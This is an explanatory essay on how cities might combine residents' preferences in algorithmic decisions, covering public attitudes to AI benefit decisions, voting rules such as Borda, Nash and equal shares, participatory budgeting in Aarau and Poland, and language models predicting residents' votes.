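In both studies, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, at every combination of speed and accuracy. The average gap was 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. In the American study, the gap reached about 13 points when the AI was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate.

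Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. Non-claimants who had claimed benefits before, or who knew a claimant, were not detectably more accurate. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the American study, but their guesses in the British study did not differ significantly from the truth.

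The British study also tested whether a right of appeal would make people more comfortable with AI. The researchers told some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Those participants believed it, but their preferences did not change significantly, though a small effect is still possible. Cities have other good reasons to offer appeals, but they shouldn't count on appeals to make residents accept more mistakes.

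Suppose a city surveys a representative sample in which 21% of people are claimants, and decides to use AI if the average answer is above 50. If non-claimants average 55 and claimants 42, the overall average is about 52. The city would conclude that the public prefers AI, although the people who would suffer the wrongful refusals prefer a human. Asking non-claimants to consider claimants' interests wouldn't reliably solve this, since they tend to overestimate how much claimants favor AI.

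Non-claimants have a legitimate interest too, because they help pay for the system, and the six-point gap is modest. But a faster system may save a taxpayer only a little money, while a wrongful refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. The city should at least report claimants' answers separately and recruit enough claimants to make those answers reliable. All three studies recruited participants through an online research platform, so they probably missed many claimants who struggle with computers and may have the most to fear from an automated system.

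### What an average street rating hides

A city can identify benefit claimants from its records, but it may not know which residents will disagree about a street. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) draws on two studies in Montréal that looked for such disagreements.

In one study, researchers interviewed 28 people recruited through community organisations and grouped their descriptions of streets into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity, which covers safety and whether different people feel they belong. Twelve participants then rated images of 20 streets from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), first alone and then as a group after discussion. In a separate exercise, 17 people ranked seven images on 12 criteria.

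People agreed more about which streets looked good than about which were inclusive. In the ranking exercise, agreement on "inclusive" and "practical" was near zero, so one person's ranking barely helped predict another's. Discussion brought ratings closer on all four criteria, but inclusivity remained more disputed than aesthetics. Blurry images explained some of the disagreement, though Mushkani found in his thesis that people still disagreed about inclusivity when the images were clear.

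In *Street Review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) report that accessibility and safety made up 46% of interview statements by participants with impaired mobility but 14% of those by young adults, who talked most about appearance and upkeep. One participant, whose mother uses a wheelchair, said that "even a small flight of stairs means we have to turn around". Participants with impaired mobility rated streets about 1.8 on average for inclusivity, compared with 2.3 among LGBTQ participants. The first group had only two people and the second had five, too few to show what either group thinks across Montréal.

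Average ratings can hide differences between residents. Suppose 12 people rate two streets for accessibility. On the first street, ten people give a 3 and two wheelchair users give a 1 because they can't get past some steps. On the second, eight people give a 3 and four give a 2 because the pavement is uneven. Both streets average 2.67. A city that ranks repairs by average score would treat them as equally urgent, even though two people can't use the first street.

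Combining the criteria into one score loses more information. Practicality and aesthetics were almost unrelated in the Montréal ratings, with a correlation of −0.05, so a pretty street could score well overall despite being hard to use. The researchers trained a model on the ratings and applied it to 45,000 images from across the city. Participants linked inclusivity about equally to accessibility and aesthetics, but the model's inclusivity scores were more closely related to aesthetics than to accessibility. A city that used those scores to set its spending could favour planting trees over removing steps.

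In the second study, participants compared pairs of AI-generated images of public spaces on criteria such as safety and comfort, and the researchers used their choices to adjust the image generator. They then asked 25 residents to compare its output with that of the original version. In 2,100 comparisons, residents preferred the adjusted version 700 times and the original 300 times, and chose "neutral" 1,100 times. The adjusted version was therefore preferred in 70% of the comparisons where residents stated a preference, but in only a third of all comparisons. Neutral answers were more common when the images looked alike or when a criterion depended on something an image couldn't show. A survey that forced a choice would have recorded many of these answers as preferences.

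Mushkani recommends that cities use a single benchmark only where people largely agree and have negotiated it openly, and otherwise publish separate results for different groups. Separate results would have exposed the problem with the steps. But each group's score is also an average, so it can hide disagreements within the group, for example among older women. If a group has only two people, its score may mostly reflect their personalities. Separate scores are most useful as a sign that the city should visit the street and talk to the people who rated it badly.

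### When residents want something that isn't on the list

A more basic objection is that residents may not want any of the options. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this argument using San Francisco's school assignment system. From 2011, families ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm gave children places as high on their lists as capacity and priority rules allowed. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 the system was clearly not achieving this, and the school board voted to redesign it.

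The algorithm could satisfy families' rankings and still fail them, because the rankings left out much of what families wanted. Parents needed time to tour schools and search disorganised websites, and often relied on friends' opinions. A family without a car might rank a nearby school first because no bus went to the one they preferred. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council asked for high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, so that children could get a good education without leaving their communities, but parents could not express this request by ranking existing schools.

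The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, though many still enrolled in under-served schools. This was a success by the algorithm's objective, but getting a first choice does little for a family whose realistic options are all bad. Robertson and Salehi add that schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child in the city had received their first choice.

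The same problem affects the third study by Dong and colleagues, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs with different speeds and error rates. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while the two groups weighed errors similarly. The researchers suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. But every option was an AI program, so claimants who wanted a human to decide could not say so. A city relying on this study alone could mistake the AI program claimants disliked least for one they supported.

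A city can let residents add their own options to a survey. New York's mayor's office tried this for a citywide sustainability plan, using a method described in *Wiki Surveys*. The office started with 25 ideas, such as requiring energy upgrades in big buildings, and showed residents two at a time. Residents picked the better one and could submit their own ideas for others to vote on. The office hoped to hear from people who don't attend public meetings. This method adds options to the list, but participants are still volunteers, and the city can still ignore an expensive idea that wins.

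Robertson and Salehi still think collecting preferences can build trust when people have roughly equal power and resources. To learn more from families, they suggest asking parents how much they value a short journey or a language programme, instead of having them rank schools by reputation. Parents could also comment on the system's rules, such as whether siblings or neighbours should get priority, and discuss the results with other families.

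Asking families to rank a fixed list of schools is sensible when a district has to place children this autumn in the schools it already has. But it is a mistake to use the same rankings to decide what to build or where to run buses. If few families rank a school highly, the district knows it is unpopular, but it has to ask them whether they want better teaching there, a bus to another school, or a new school nearby.

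## Choosing a rule for combining preferences

Once a city knows what residents want, or how each plan would affect them, it needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning that information into one decision. Reasonable rules can lead to different plans from the same information, so whoever picks the rule has some influence over which residents benefit.

### The sum, worst-off and Nash rules

Suppose a city is considering three schedules for its repair crews. Each would cut the days residents wait for a repair, but by different amounts in three districts: Northfield (5,000 residents), Harbour (3,000) and Hillside (2,000).

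| Plan | Northfield | Harbour | Hillside | Total (person-days) | Smallest gain | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 36,000 | 0 | None (product is zero) |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 30,000 | 3 | 10,986 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 34,000 | 1 | 11,090 |

If b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₙ are the benefits that a plan brings to each of n residents, the rules are:

- Sum rule: choose the plan with the largest b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ.
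- Worst-off rule: choose the plan with the largest min(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ), the smallest benefit that anyone gets.
- Nash rule: choose the plan with the largest b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ.

The sum rule picks A, which saves 5,000 × 6 + 3,000 × 2 = 36,000 person-days. Traffic engineers follow the same rule when they minimise everyone's total delay at a junction. The worst-off rule picks B, which saves everyone at least three days.

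The Nash rule, which John Nash devised for bargaining between two people, multiplies everyone's benefits together and picks the plan with the largest product, which here is C. Adding the natural logarithms of the benefits is easier than multiplying 10,000 numbers and puts the plans in the same order. C scores 8,000 × ln 4 + 2,000 × ln 1, or about 11,090, and B scores 10,000 × ln 3, or about 10,986. A loses because Hillside's zero makes the whole product zero. Under this rule, doubling a small benefit counts as much as doubling a large one, so it favours people who gain little without ignoring everyone else.

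The sum rule has the advantage of counting every day equally, whoever saves it. The economist John Harsanyi defended this kind of rule by imagining people who must choose without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. Such a person could expect to save 3.6 days under A, 3.4 under C and 3 under B. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to choose a society's basic institutions, but concluded that people would not gamble with something so important and would choose the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off. His argument is weaker for potholes than for emergency housing, where a bad result can ruin someone's life.

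Both rules can produce extreme results. If another plan saved Northfield eight days and Harbour two but made Hillside wait three days longer, its total would be 40,000, so the sum rule would rank it above A. The worst-off rule would rank B above a plan that saved 8,000 people ten days each and Hillside 2.9 days, because B saves Hillside a tenth of a day more.

The worst-off rule can also give a different result depending on who counts as worst off. The table uses the residents who gain least, but a city may care more about those left waiting longest. If residents now wait 20 days in Northfield, 10 in Harbour and 5 in Hillside, the longest remaining wait is 14 days under A, 17 under B and 16 under C. A city that wants to shorten the longest wait would therefore pick A, even though it gives Hillside nothing. Cities face a similar choice between total benefit and equality when they send out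 inspectors.

The Nash rule's choice depends heavily on the baseline, even though the rule looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose waits would have fallen by half a day everywhere without any new plan. The true gains are then 2.5 days for everyone under B, and 3.5, 3.5 and 0.5 days under C. The Nash rule now picks B, which scores 9,163 to C's 8,636. A vendor or department that wants C to win therefore has a reason to argue about the baseline.

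### Combining rankings

A city often has no measure of benefit as clear as days, so it can only ask residents to rank the options. The Borda count turns these rankings into points. With m options, a resident's favourite gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. Researchers have also used it to combine software's predictions of how people would rank options.

If residents rank the repair plans by how many days they would save, Northfield's order is A, C, B; Harbour's is C, B, A; and Hillside's is B, C, A. With three options, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. A gets 10,000 points, B gets 7,000, and C wins with 13,000.

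Now suppose an official adds plan D, which saves Northfield five days and Harbour one but makes Hillside wait a day longer. Every resident prefers A to D, and nobody changes their mind about A or C. With four options, A beats C by 20,000 points to 18,000 because D comes between them on Northfield's ballots, which puts A two points ahead of C there instead of one.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some flaw of this kind. His theorem covers a finite group of voters who each rank at least three options. It says that no rule can turn every possible set of their rankings into a single consistent ranking for the group and also meet these conditions:

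- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No voter is a dictator, someone whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's preference.

The Borda count fails the second condition, as plan D showed. A city might try to avoid this by holding a separate majority vote on each pair of options, but the results may not form a ranking. For example, a street might have room for only one of a bus lane, parking or trees. A third of residents rank them in that order, a third prefer parking, then trees, then the bus lane, and a third prefer trees, then the bus lane, then parking. Two-thirds prefer the bus lane to parking, two-thirds prefer parking to trees, and two-thirds prefer trees to the bus lane. Whichever option the city builds, two-thirds of residents would prefer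 one specific alternative.

Arrow's theorem shows that no method of ranking three or more options can work for every set of resident preferences, respect unanimous wishes, rank any two options without being affected by the others, and keep any single resident from having complete control. Majority voting avoids this problem when there are only two options. It also avoids it for something like a parking fee, as long as each resident has an ideal fee and likes other fees less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's ideal fee then beats every other fee. When a city needs to rank three or more very different plans, it should pay attention to who chooses the plans on the list, because adding or removing one can change how the others rank.

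### Voting tactically

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem in the 1970s about rules that accept any rankings from voters, always choose exactly one winner without using chance, and allow at least three options to win. If no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, then one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

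The four-plan vote shows why a voter might lie. Harbour's 3,000 residents prefer C to A, which is about to win. If they all pretend to like D better than A, A falls to 17,000 points and C wins with 18,000. But if Northfield's residents respond by ranking C last, C drops to 13,000 and A ties for first place with B, which is Northfield's true last choice.

The theorem shows that when a ballot has three or more possible winners, honesty can't always be every resident's best strategy unless the city lets one person decide or uses a lottery. It doesn't show how often lying works. A resident acting alone usually knows too little about other people's votes to gain much by lying. But an organised group can poll its members and tell them how to vote, so a complicated ballot may favour the residents who already have the most influence at council meetings.

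### What comparing benefits assumes

Arrow's result applies to rules that use only rankings. A ranking shows that Hillside prefers C to A, but not by how much, or whether this matters more to Hillside than the opposite preference matters to Northfield. If a city has a measure of benefit that it can compare between people, it can use the sum rule, which avoids Arrow's result because it uses this extra information. The sum rule can rank any set of plans, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and ranks A and C the same way whether or not D is on the list.

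To use the sum rule, the city has to assume that a day of waiting is equally bad for everyone. Suppose many people in Hillside are waiting for lift repairs, so a day matters more there. If it matters exactly twice as much, all three plans total 36,000, and if it matters more than that, B has the highest total. For the worst-off rule, the city doesn't need to know how much more one person gains than another, but it does need to know who gains least. The Nash rule requires neither, because doubling all of Hillside's benefits multiplies every plan's product by the same factor, so C still has the highest product. It does require a meaningful zero, which is why the half-day baseline mattered so much.

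The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparing benefits between people is a value judgement, because nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. He was right that a city can't measure this, but it can hardly avoid making the comparison. If it counts every day equally, it has judged that a day with a broken lift matters as much as a day with a dim street lamp. It is better for the city to state that judgement openly, so that people in Hillside can object.

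Even with comparable measures of benefit, residents have an incentive to exaggerate if the city asks them how much they would gain. The city can avoid this by using things it measures itself, such as waiting times, but it may then overlook anything it didn't think to record.

### Giving each group a share

All these rules can leave a large group with nothing it wants. That may be unavoidable when a city must choose a single signal plan, but a city dividing a budget can fund different projects for different people. Proportionality requires that a group's share of control over the outcome match its size, so that a fifth of voters can direct about a fifth of the money.

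Many cities use participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. Most fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out. In Warsaw in 2021, 39% of voters directed 46% of the money to cycling projects, according to the University of Warsaw. Another 4.5% wanted a school running track that would have cost 3.2% of the money, but it received no funding.

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, propose giving each voter an equal part of the budget that can pay only for projects that voter supports. When voters simply approve projects, the usual version works like this:

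1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. For each project, add up the money its supporters have left. Drop the project if they can't afford it.
3. Split each remaining project's cost as equally as possible among its supporters, without charging anyone more than they have left. Divide the cost by the largest payment. The result, the effective vote count, equals the number of supporters if everyone can pay the same, and is lower if some are short of money.
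4. Fund the project with the highest effective vote count, subtract the payments and return to step 2. Stop when no projects are left.

Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100,000 euros. Six of them approve a sports hall and a cycle path, at 50,000 euros each, and the other four approve a garden for 40,000. If the projects with the most votes are funded first, the sports hall and the cycle path use up the whole budget, and the four voters who wanted the garden get nothing.

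Under equal shares, each voter starts with 10,000 euros. The sports hall and the cycle path tie with six effective votes each, so the city draws lots. If the sports hall wins, its six supporters pay 8,333 euros each and have 10,000 left between them, too little for the cycle path. The garden's four supporters have 40,000 euros, exactly what it costs, so the city funds it too. The six voters get a project worth 50,000 euros, the four get one worth 40,000, and 10,000 remains unspent.

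Equal shares does worse than counting votes on one measure, which is how much money goes to projects the average voter approves. When the city counts votes, 100,000 euros go to projects that six people approve and nothing goes to projects the other four approve, an average of 60,000 per voter. Under equal shares, the average is 46,000. A city that applied the sum rule to this measure would prefer counting votes, while one that applied the worst-off or Nash rule would prefer the sports hall and the garden.

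Equal shares gives a guarantee even to small groups. *Mathematical guarantees*, a page on a website about the method, explains that 1% of voters can always pay for a project that costs 1% of the budget if it is the only one they support. Under the standard method, the same project might need the support of more than 30% of voters. The guarantee is weaker for people who vote for several projects, since they may have spent their share of the budget before the city reaches their favourite.

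Unspent money is a much bigger problem in real votes than in this example. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, simulated equal shares on data from seven Polish cities and found that the basic version used an average of only 32% of the money in citywide votes. Cities therefore raise every voter's share one unit at a time, as if the budget were larger, and rerun the method, stopping before the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. This raised average use to 98%. It wouldn't help the ten voters, because the next project they could afford is the cycle path, and funding all three projects would exceed the budget, at 140,000 euros. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) instead proposes letting voters exceed their shares within a limit.

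### Equal shares in Aarau and Poland

Aarau, a Swiss city of about 22,600 people, used equal shares in 2023 for its first participatory budget, worth 50,000 Swiss francs. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that residents proposed 161 ideas, from which the city put 33 projects on the ballot. The 1,703 voters each spread 10 points over at least three projects. Equal shares funded 17 projects, while choosing projects by total points would have funded seven.

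Equal shares did not fund Wild Bees' Paradise. A third of voters supported the project, making it the third most popular, but it would have taken 40% of the budget. Counting points would have funded it, but according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, that method would have chosen only citywide projects and ones in the central district, while equal shares chose projects from every district.

Before the vote, 54% of residents in the matched survey sample preferred equal shares to counting points, and 45% thought it fairer. Afterwards, 80% preferred it and 89% thought it fairer. Part of the rise may come from a change of example, because the first survey described a simple made-up vote and the second showed Aarau's real results. Only 53% of voters understood how equal shares picks winners, and 41% thought it fair that popular projects can't easily get funding. Supporters of Wild Bees' Paradise still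 tended to prefer equal shares, though they were also more common among people who switched to favouring counting points.

By the end of 2024, Aarau had finished nine of the 17 projects and given five others more time. The remaining three could not go ahead, mainly because they were impractical or too expensive. Funding many small projects helps residents less if some are never carried out.

The Polish town of Wieliczka had used the method two months before Aarau to divide a million złoty (about 220,000 euros) among environmental projects. It funded 30 of 64 projects, and 18% of the 6,586 voters got none of the projects they voted for, according to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023). Choosing the projects with the most votes would have left 28% without any project they voted for and would have funded none in the southern part of the municipality.

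Some projects lost narrowly. Supporters of an outdoor lesson project that cost 50,000 złoty had 49,998 left after paying for other projects. The town could not just add the missing two złoty, because the winning projects had used all but 4,921 of the million-złoty budget, so funding the lesson would have meant dropping another project. Supporters of a project that loses this narrowly might reasonably want to check the calculation, and Wieliczka published a technical report that lets them do so.

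Half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, so if that project lost, their share of the budget funded nothing they had chosen. Świecie, another Polish municipality, responded by requiring at least three choices when it adopted equal shares later that year. It also excluded any project whose share of the vote was less than a third of its share of the budget. This rule removed one project, which 14.7% of voters wanted but would have cost 48.2% of the budget, according to *Świecie 2023*. Świecie funded 17 of 22 projects, and Pournaras and colleagues calculate that counting votes would have funded nine.

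The method has since spread. The University of Warsaw reported in April 2025 that Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands had used it, and that the Polish city of Pruszków had adopted it for its whole participatory budget of about 2.2 million złoty. A version called Komitee Equal Shares also gives some of the money to groups that judge what is good for the community, so that residents can express their views on the public interest as well as their own preferences. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how a committee of 38 residents used this version in 2025 to divide 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 of 121 proposals.

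### What equal shares costs

In the real votes that used equal shares, researchers compared the results with what counting the same ballots would have produced. Larger comparisons apply equal shares to past votes that were decided by counting. *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction* does this for Warsaw's votes from 2020 to 2022. With equal shares, the average voter would have seen six of their chosen projects win instead of 4.5, and the proportion of voters with at least one winning project would have risen from about 87% to 93%. But the projects the average voter chose would have received 24% of the budget, down from 27%.

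The loss is small and has the same cause as in the ten-voter example. Counting votes comes close to maximising the money spent on projects people voted for, so almost any other method will do worse by that measure. Faliszewski and colleagues found that the loss was largest in citywide votes in Warsaw, at 13%. In those votes, equal shares would have reduced the proportion of people who voted for no winning project from 16% to 6%.

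Which result matters more depends on what a project is worth to a voter. Counting winning projects gives a flower bed the same weight as a swimming pool, which makes a method that funds many small things look better. If we count money instead, a method that funds a few big things looks better, because a pool that costs 50 times as much is treated as 50 times more valuable. Neither number measures how much residents benefit. The fall in the number of people who get nothing is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how much a pool is worth, though someone who gets one flower bed still counts as a winner.

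Most of these figures come from people with a stake in the method. Two of its inventors, Peters and Skowron, run the website that published the Warsaw simulation, and both worked on the seven-city study. The Aarau researchers helped design the vote they evaluated. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023), a student project, reached a similar conclusion from 35 Amsterdam votes. Equal shares did better on every measure of fairness studied, with slightly lower total satisfaction.

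The method also changes what a city builds. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*, simulated it on 345 past votes and found an average loss in budget share of 7% for public space, 6% for urban greenery and 5% for public transport, while welfare, education and culture gained. Some of this corrects an earlier imbalance. In Warsaw's Bielany district in 2020, education projects received 33% of the votes but only 5% of the money, and Faliszewski and colleagues calculate that equal shares would have given them 26%. But a city that needs storm drains could end up funding many small, popular projects instead, leaving its streets at risk of flooding.

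Earlier votes are an imperfect guide, because residents would propose different projects if they knew that cheap ones need fewer votes. In Aarau, the average project on the ballot would have cost 14% of the budget, about half the usual share in the 345 earlier votes. Maharjan and colleagues found smaller losses for public space and greenery in Aarau and Wieliczka than in their simulations. But the result for greenery in Wieliczka is weak evidence, because every project there had to be environmental.

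The University of Warsaw's article goes too far when it says there are practically no arguments against equal shares and calls it resistant to manipulation. A resident who is confident that a popular park will win can leave it off their ballot, let their neighbours pay for it and save their own money for something else. Phragmén's rule is another proportional method. Voters receive money gradually and at the same rate, and the city funds a project as soon as its supporters can afford it. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis, 2026) proves that the two methods give groups equally strong numerical guarantees, up to small constant factors, although equal shares satisfies stronger formal conditions.

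Supporters of large projects have a more basic objection to equal shares. A town may benefit more from one good library than from 15 benches and murals, but a third of voters can't buy a library that costs 40% of the budget, even if nobody dislikes it. This is a good reason not to use equal shares for all of a city's spending. The objection matters less for participatory budgets, which are usually small. Polish law, for example, requires major cities to spend at least 0.5% of their annual budget this way, and the council can still pay for the library out of the rest.

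Representing voters proportionally is also not the same as representing residents proportionally. In Aarau, 1,330 voters lived in the city, about 6% of its population, and another 373 came from elsewhere. If few people in a poor district vote, the method of equal shares gives that district little money. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest that a city could give voters from such districts larger shares of the budget. That would help the district as a whole, but its few voters would still be choosing for everyone else who lives there.

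### What no rule should settle

All of these rules take the list of options as given. Suppose plan A saves Northfield so much time because the city has stopped accepting repair requests in any language but English, and most people in Hillside speak another language. The numbers in the table are the same, so the sum rule still picks A. Equal shares can go wrong similarly. If 10% of voters want to spend 10% of a budget on keeping a religious minority out of a park, proportionality would support giving them the money. Neither option should be on the list, because each violates residents' rights.

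In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that individual rights can conflict even with a unanimous preference. For example, a city might offer one free doorbell camera to two neighbours, Ann and Ben. Ann would prefer no camera, but if there must be one, she wants it on her own door, where she controls it. Ben would most like the camera on Ann's door, so that she has the bother of running it, but he would rather have it on his own door than have no camera. If each may decide about their own door, Ann's choice ranks no camera above a camera on her door, and Ben's ranks a camera on his door above no camera. But both would rather have the camera on Ann's door than on Ben's, so each of the three outcomes ranks below another. A city that respects their rights will put the camera on Ben's door, and the two can still agree to move it to Ann's.

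The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to taking decisions about rights away from voters. He argues that people disagree about rights as sincerely as they disagree about policy, so an elected legislature should settle those disagreements by majority vote. His objection is serious, especially when the alternative is a list written by a vendor or a city lawyer. But a council can vote on which rights will limit all its systems without voting again each time a right gets in the way. Members voting on a general rule are less likely to know whether they or their supporters will need it.

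No rule can settle how to weigh a minority's intense interests against a majority's mild ones. Suppose a new bus route would save 9,000 people a minute a day, but 100 people would lose an hour a day because their stop would close. The majority would vote for the route, and it would also pass the sum rule, since it saves 9,000 minutes and loses 6,000. If 200 people lost an hour, the majority would still vote for it, but it would fail the sum rule. It would fail the worst-off rule even if only one person lost an hour. None of these rules takes into account that losing an hour might make someone lose their job, while hardly anyone would notice an extra minute.

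A city that uses the sum rule should count lost jobs as well as saved minutes, but somebody has to decide how many saved minutes are worth one job, and the rule doesn't determine that number. The city can't reasonably refuse all such trades, because if it never let small conveniences outweigh a serious harm to a few people, it could hardly allow cars on its streets.

Some economists would let residents show how strongly they feel. Under quadratic voting, everyone gets the same number of credits and needs more of them for each additional vote on the same question. One vote takes one credit, two take four in total, and ten take 100, so residents can save their credits for what matters most to them. This is better than ignoring intensity, but with equal credits, votes only show what each person cares about most, not who cares more. Someone who could lose their job over the bus route gets no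 more credits than someone who finds it mildly annoying. Aarau's 10 points have the same limit.

A good argument against leaving these questions to officials' judgement is that an official who decides case by case how strongly residents feel will hear most from those who complain often and well. A fixed rule at least protects people who never call. A council can keep some of that protection by deciding in public, before anyone draws the bus route, how much weight to give a lost hour and whether any plan may take an hour from one resident.

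## Letting models of residents vote

Residents can help choose the general rules for handling repair requests, but a city can't hold a vote every time a crew has to decide which of two fallen trees to clear first. Instead, the city could ask some residents to judge a few dozen such cases, fit a statistical model to each person's answers, and have the models vote on every new case. Researchers call this virtual democracy. It can be useful when asking people is expensive or a decision can't wait, according to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023).

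### Matching food donations in Pittsburgh

The method's best-known test took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and canteens. Volunteers drive the food to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity's dispatchers picked a recipient for each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose whichever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to give more to needier places, but feared this would mean longer drives. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers let the people involved decide how to balance need and driving distance.

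The researchers built 23 models: three for staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two made-up recipients should get a donation. The questions varied eight features: travel time, the number of people the recipient serves, access to fresh food in its area, the area's median income and poverty rate, weeks since its last donation, how many donations it had received in the past three months, and whether the food on offer was of a common type. Software then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature. A recipient's score is

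score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + … + weight₈ × feature₈

and the model assumes that the participant usually, but not always, picks the recipient with the higher score.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to the features. The researchers showed each participant graphs of their rule and of the model learned from their answers, without saying which was which, and asked which represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new questions, the learned models matched people's answers 83% of the time on average and the written rules 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% for one participant, little better than chance, to 94% for another.

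For each donation, every model ranks all the available recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. Almost all participants thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since there were only three staff members, each of their models got about 15 votes out of 100, while each recipient organisation's model got three. The people who eat the food had no models. The researchers relied on recipient organisations to represent them, partly because the charity could not contact them.

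The researchers then ran the models on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the results with what dispatchers had actually done.

| | Dispatchers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |

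The models spread the food more widely and still shortened the drives, but voting may not be the reason. Lee and colleagues think dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently, because those came to mind. Any formula that considered all 380 recipients every time would avoid this, and the researchers did not test a simpler one, such as a formula written by staff alone. The simulation also included only some of the constraints dispatchers face.

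Participants said that involving several groups made the system fairer and increased their trust in it. One called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". A volunteer who cared most about poverty and access to food agreed that it was fair but trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave these factors little weight. Nearly everyone was glad that a dispatcher would still make the final choice. All the participants had volunteered for the project, so residents who never took part may be less enthusiastic.

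### Language models as stand-ins

The Pittsburgh project took a year and needed four or five sessions with each person who completed it. Language models could take much less time, because they can predict someone's views from a short description. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested this on 267 Brazilians who had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. After training on half of the participants, language models correctly predicted the other half's choices about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were more accurate for liberals than for centrists and conservatives, and for graduates than for everyone else, even when the training data contained equal numbers from each group.

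These models were given only traits such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and no choices made by the people they were predicting, so two people with the same traits would get the same predicted vote. The predictions can still help a city estimate what a whole population wants. The choices of a 5% sample, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267 participants. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining people raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predicted choices raised it by only seven to ten percentage points.

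A good estimate of the average can hide large errors about particular groups. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer as American residents and compared their answers with those of 843 real people. Respondents rated their support for an affordable-housing project on a four-point scale, once with the project two miles from their home and once with it an eighth of a mile away. People's support fell when the project was closer, by 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters. In the answers of the best model, Qwen 2.5 14B, this gap was 0.242. It was the only model to meet the researchers' standard for accuracy, but it did so because its errors cancelled out.

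| Extra fall in support among homeowners | Real people | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Republicans | 0.335 | 0.044 |
| Independents | 0.326 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.285 | 0.242 |

A planner who relied on this model would think that Republican owners and renters react almost identically to a nearby project. The planner would also greatly overestimate agreement within each group, since the model's answers within a group typically had about a tenth of the variance of real people's. Changing which distance came first moved the model's estimate of the gap by 0.367, more than the gap itself.

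Both studies used language models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. More detailed profiles could help too. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), a proposal for company votes, cites research in which language models predicted majority groups better than minorities but showed less bias when they had more personal information. A city might therefore have to collect more private data about minorities to represent them accurately.

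### Whether the voting rule corrects the errors

Mistakes about individuals matter less if they rarely change the result. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) examined this using Aarau's 2023 participatory budget. Language models filled in ballots for 505 of the voters, using their survey answers about personal traits, politics and the kinds of project they favoured. When a voter had preferred one project to another, the model had the same preference only about 6% of the time on the real ballot, which had 33 projects. The match was 28% in a survey with five projects and 85% in American elections with two candidates. With 33 projects, picking a few at random might do about as well as the models.

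The models' winning projects matched the real voters' much better. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the two sets of winners agreed on about 70% of comparisons, well above the figure for funding the projects with the most votes. The advantage shrank but remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), which summarises this research, concludes that inaccurate predictions do not significantly affect results under fair voting methods.

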